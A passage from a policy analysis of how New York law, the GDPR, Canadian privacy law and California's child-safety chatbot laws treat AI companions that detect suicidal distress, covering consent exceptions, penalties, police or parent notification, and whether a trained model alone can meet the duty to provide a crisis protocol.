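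A score for suicidal distress is therefore probably health data, even if it is wrong. The provider would have to justify every flag, including the wrong ones, which made up about seven in eight in the worked example.

### One message in New York and Dublin

Suppose a provider offers the same AI companion in New York and Ireland. An adult in each place types, "I've written the letters and I don't want to wake up tomorrow." The provider's classifier scores the message 0.95, stores the score and displays a local helpline.

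In New York, the provider has complied with the law. It would be breaking the law if it had no classifier or other way to recognise such a message.

In Dublin, it needs one of the GDPR's exceptions for health data, and none fits comfortably:

- **Explicit consent** works for users who gave it, but the consent has to be specific and freely given, and some people will refuse. They may include people in danger.
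- **Vital interests** can justify saving someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. Most people who can type can also consent. Even if this user couldn't, the provider had to scan everyone else's messages to find theirs.
- **Health care** covers treatment by or under professionals bound by secrecy, which doesn't describe a consumer chatbot.
- **Substantial public interest** is the most natural fit, but the provider needs an EU or national law to rely on.

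The provider could argue that its classifier detects the subject of a conversation and infers nothing about the user. Anthropic's banner fits this argument because it also appears for some fiction. But the Meta ruling weakens this argument, because the court held that the prohibition applies even if the company isn't trying to obtain sensitive information.

The provider can comply with both sets of rules, since New York's law doesn't apply to the user in Dublin, but building one product for both is difficult. A sensible design would ask European users for explicit consent to monitoring, show the helpline and delete the score immediately. The provider would still need an exception, but deleting the score leaves much less data to misuse. For users who refuse, the provider could keep a helpline permanently visible, which requires no inference about anyone.

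The penalties encourage providers to be cautious about inferring users' states. New York's maximum of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches, or $400 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Regulators rarely impose the maximum and might well not fine a company over a helpline banner, but its lawyers can't rely on that.

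Lawmakers could remove much of the uncertainty by adding the missing exception. The safeguarding condition in the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 already lets organisations, in some circumstances, process health data without consent to protect children and adults at risk. A similar EU or Irish provision could permit brief detection so that providers can offer help, but forbid them to keep the score or use it for advertising.

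### Alerting the police or parents

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law allows, but doesn't require, a company to disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it in an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, it had to decide for itself whether to call the police.

The court order that British Columbia is seeking would bind only OpenAI, so a duty for all AI companies would need legislation that clearly states when the duty applies. Lawmakers could adopt either OpenAI's strict 2025 threshold or the looser criteria that replaced it.

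Writing the looser criteria into law would change how companies apply them. If the law punishes a company for each missed attack but never for a needless police visit, the company's safest policy is to report almost everyone its classifier flags. A duty to report would work better if the law also required human review, protected reviewers who reasonably decided against a referral, and made companies publish how many reports the police found groundless.

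California extended its rules for children on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Under the state's usual timetable, it takes effect in January 2027 at the earliest. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes yearly risk assessments, independent child safety audits and crisis protocols.

Accounts differ on when operators must notify parents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), they must do so in certain cases where a child has threatened self-harm. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* gives the trigger as signs of emotional distress, while Mondaq mentions notices when a child disables safety settings. The law may contain more than one of these triggers, but some are much harder to detect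 than others. A monitor can detect a changed setting perfectly and an explicit threat fairly well, but "signs of emotional distress" could describe much of what teenagers write.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) analyses a bill that would add "crisis interruption pauses" to companion chatbots. Such a pause would need a more accurate trigger than a helpline notice does, because the pause could cut off someone who was merely sad. A second California bill, SB 300, would amend the section of SB 243 that contains the protocol, and was before the Assembly's appropriations committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

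### Would a trained model be enough?

None of the three laws in force requires a separate monitor. California requires an operator to maintain a protocol but doesn't specify which component must carry it out. New York's wording places the protocol inside the companion, so an assistant trained to recognise suicidal expression and refer users to a crisis line could comply by itself. The GDPR doesn't favour either design, since an assistant that infers that a user is in despair while composing its reply may be processing health data just as a classifier does.

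A provider that relied on the assistant alone would still need additional systems. To comply with California's reporting rule, it would have to count referrals, including those the assistant made within an ordinary reply. To comply with China's rules, it would have to give the assistant a way to reach a guardian or emergency contact.

The company would also have to show that the assistant's detection works. New York's attorney general might ask what efforts it had made, and an auditor under Adam's Law might ask for error rates. The company could answer by running the assistant on a fixed set of test conversations, but it would need to repeat the test whenever it retrained the model or changed the system prompt. With a separate classifier, it could avoid most of this retesting.
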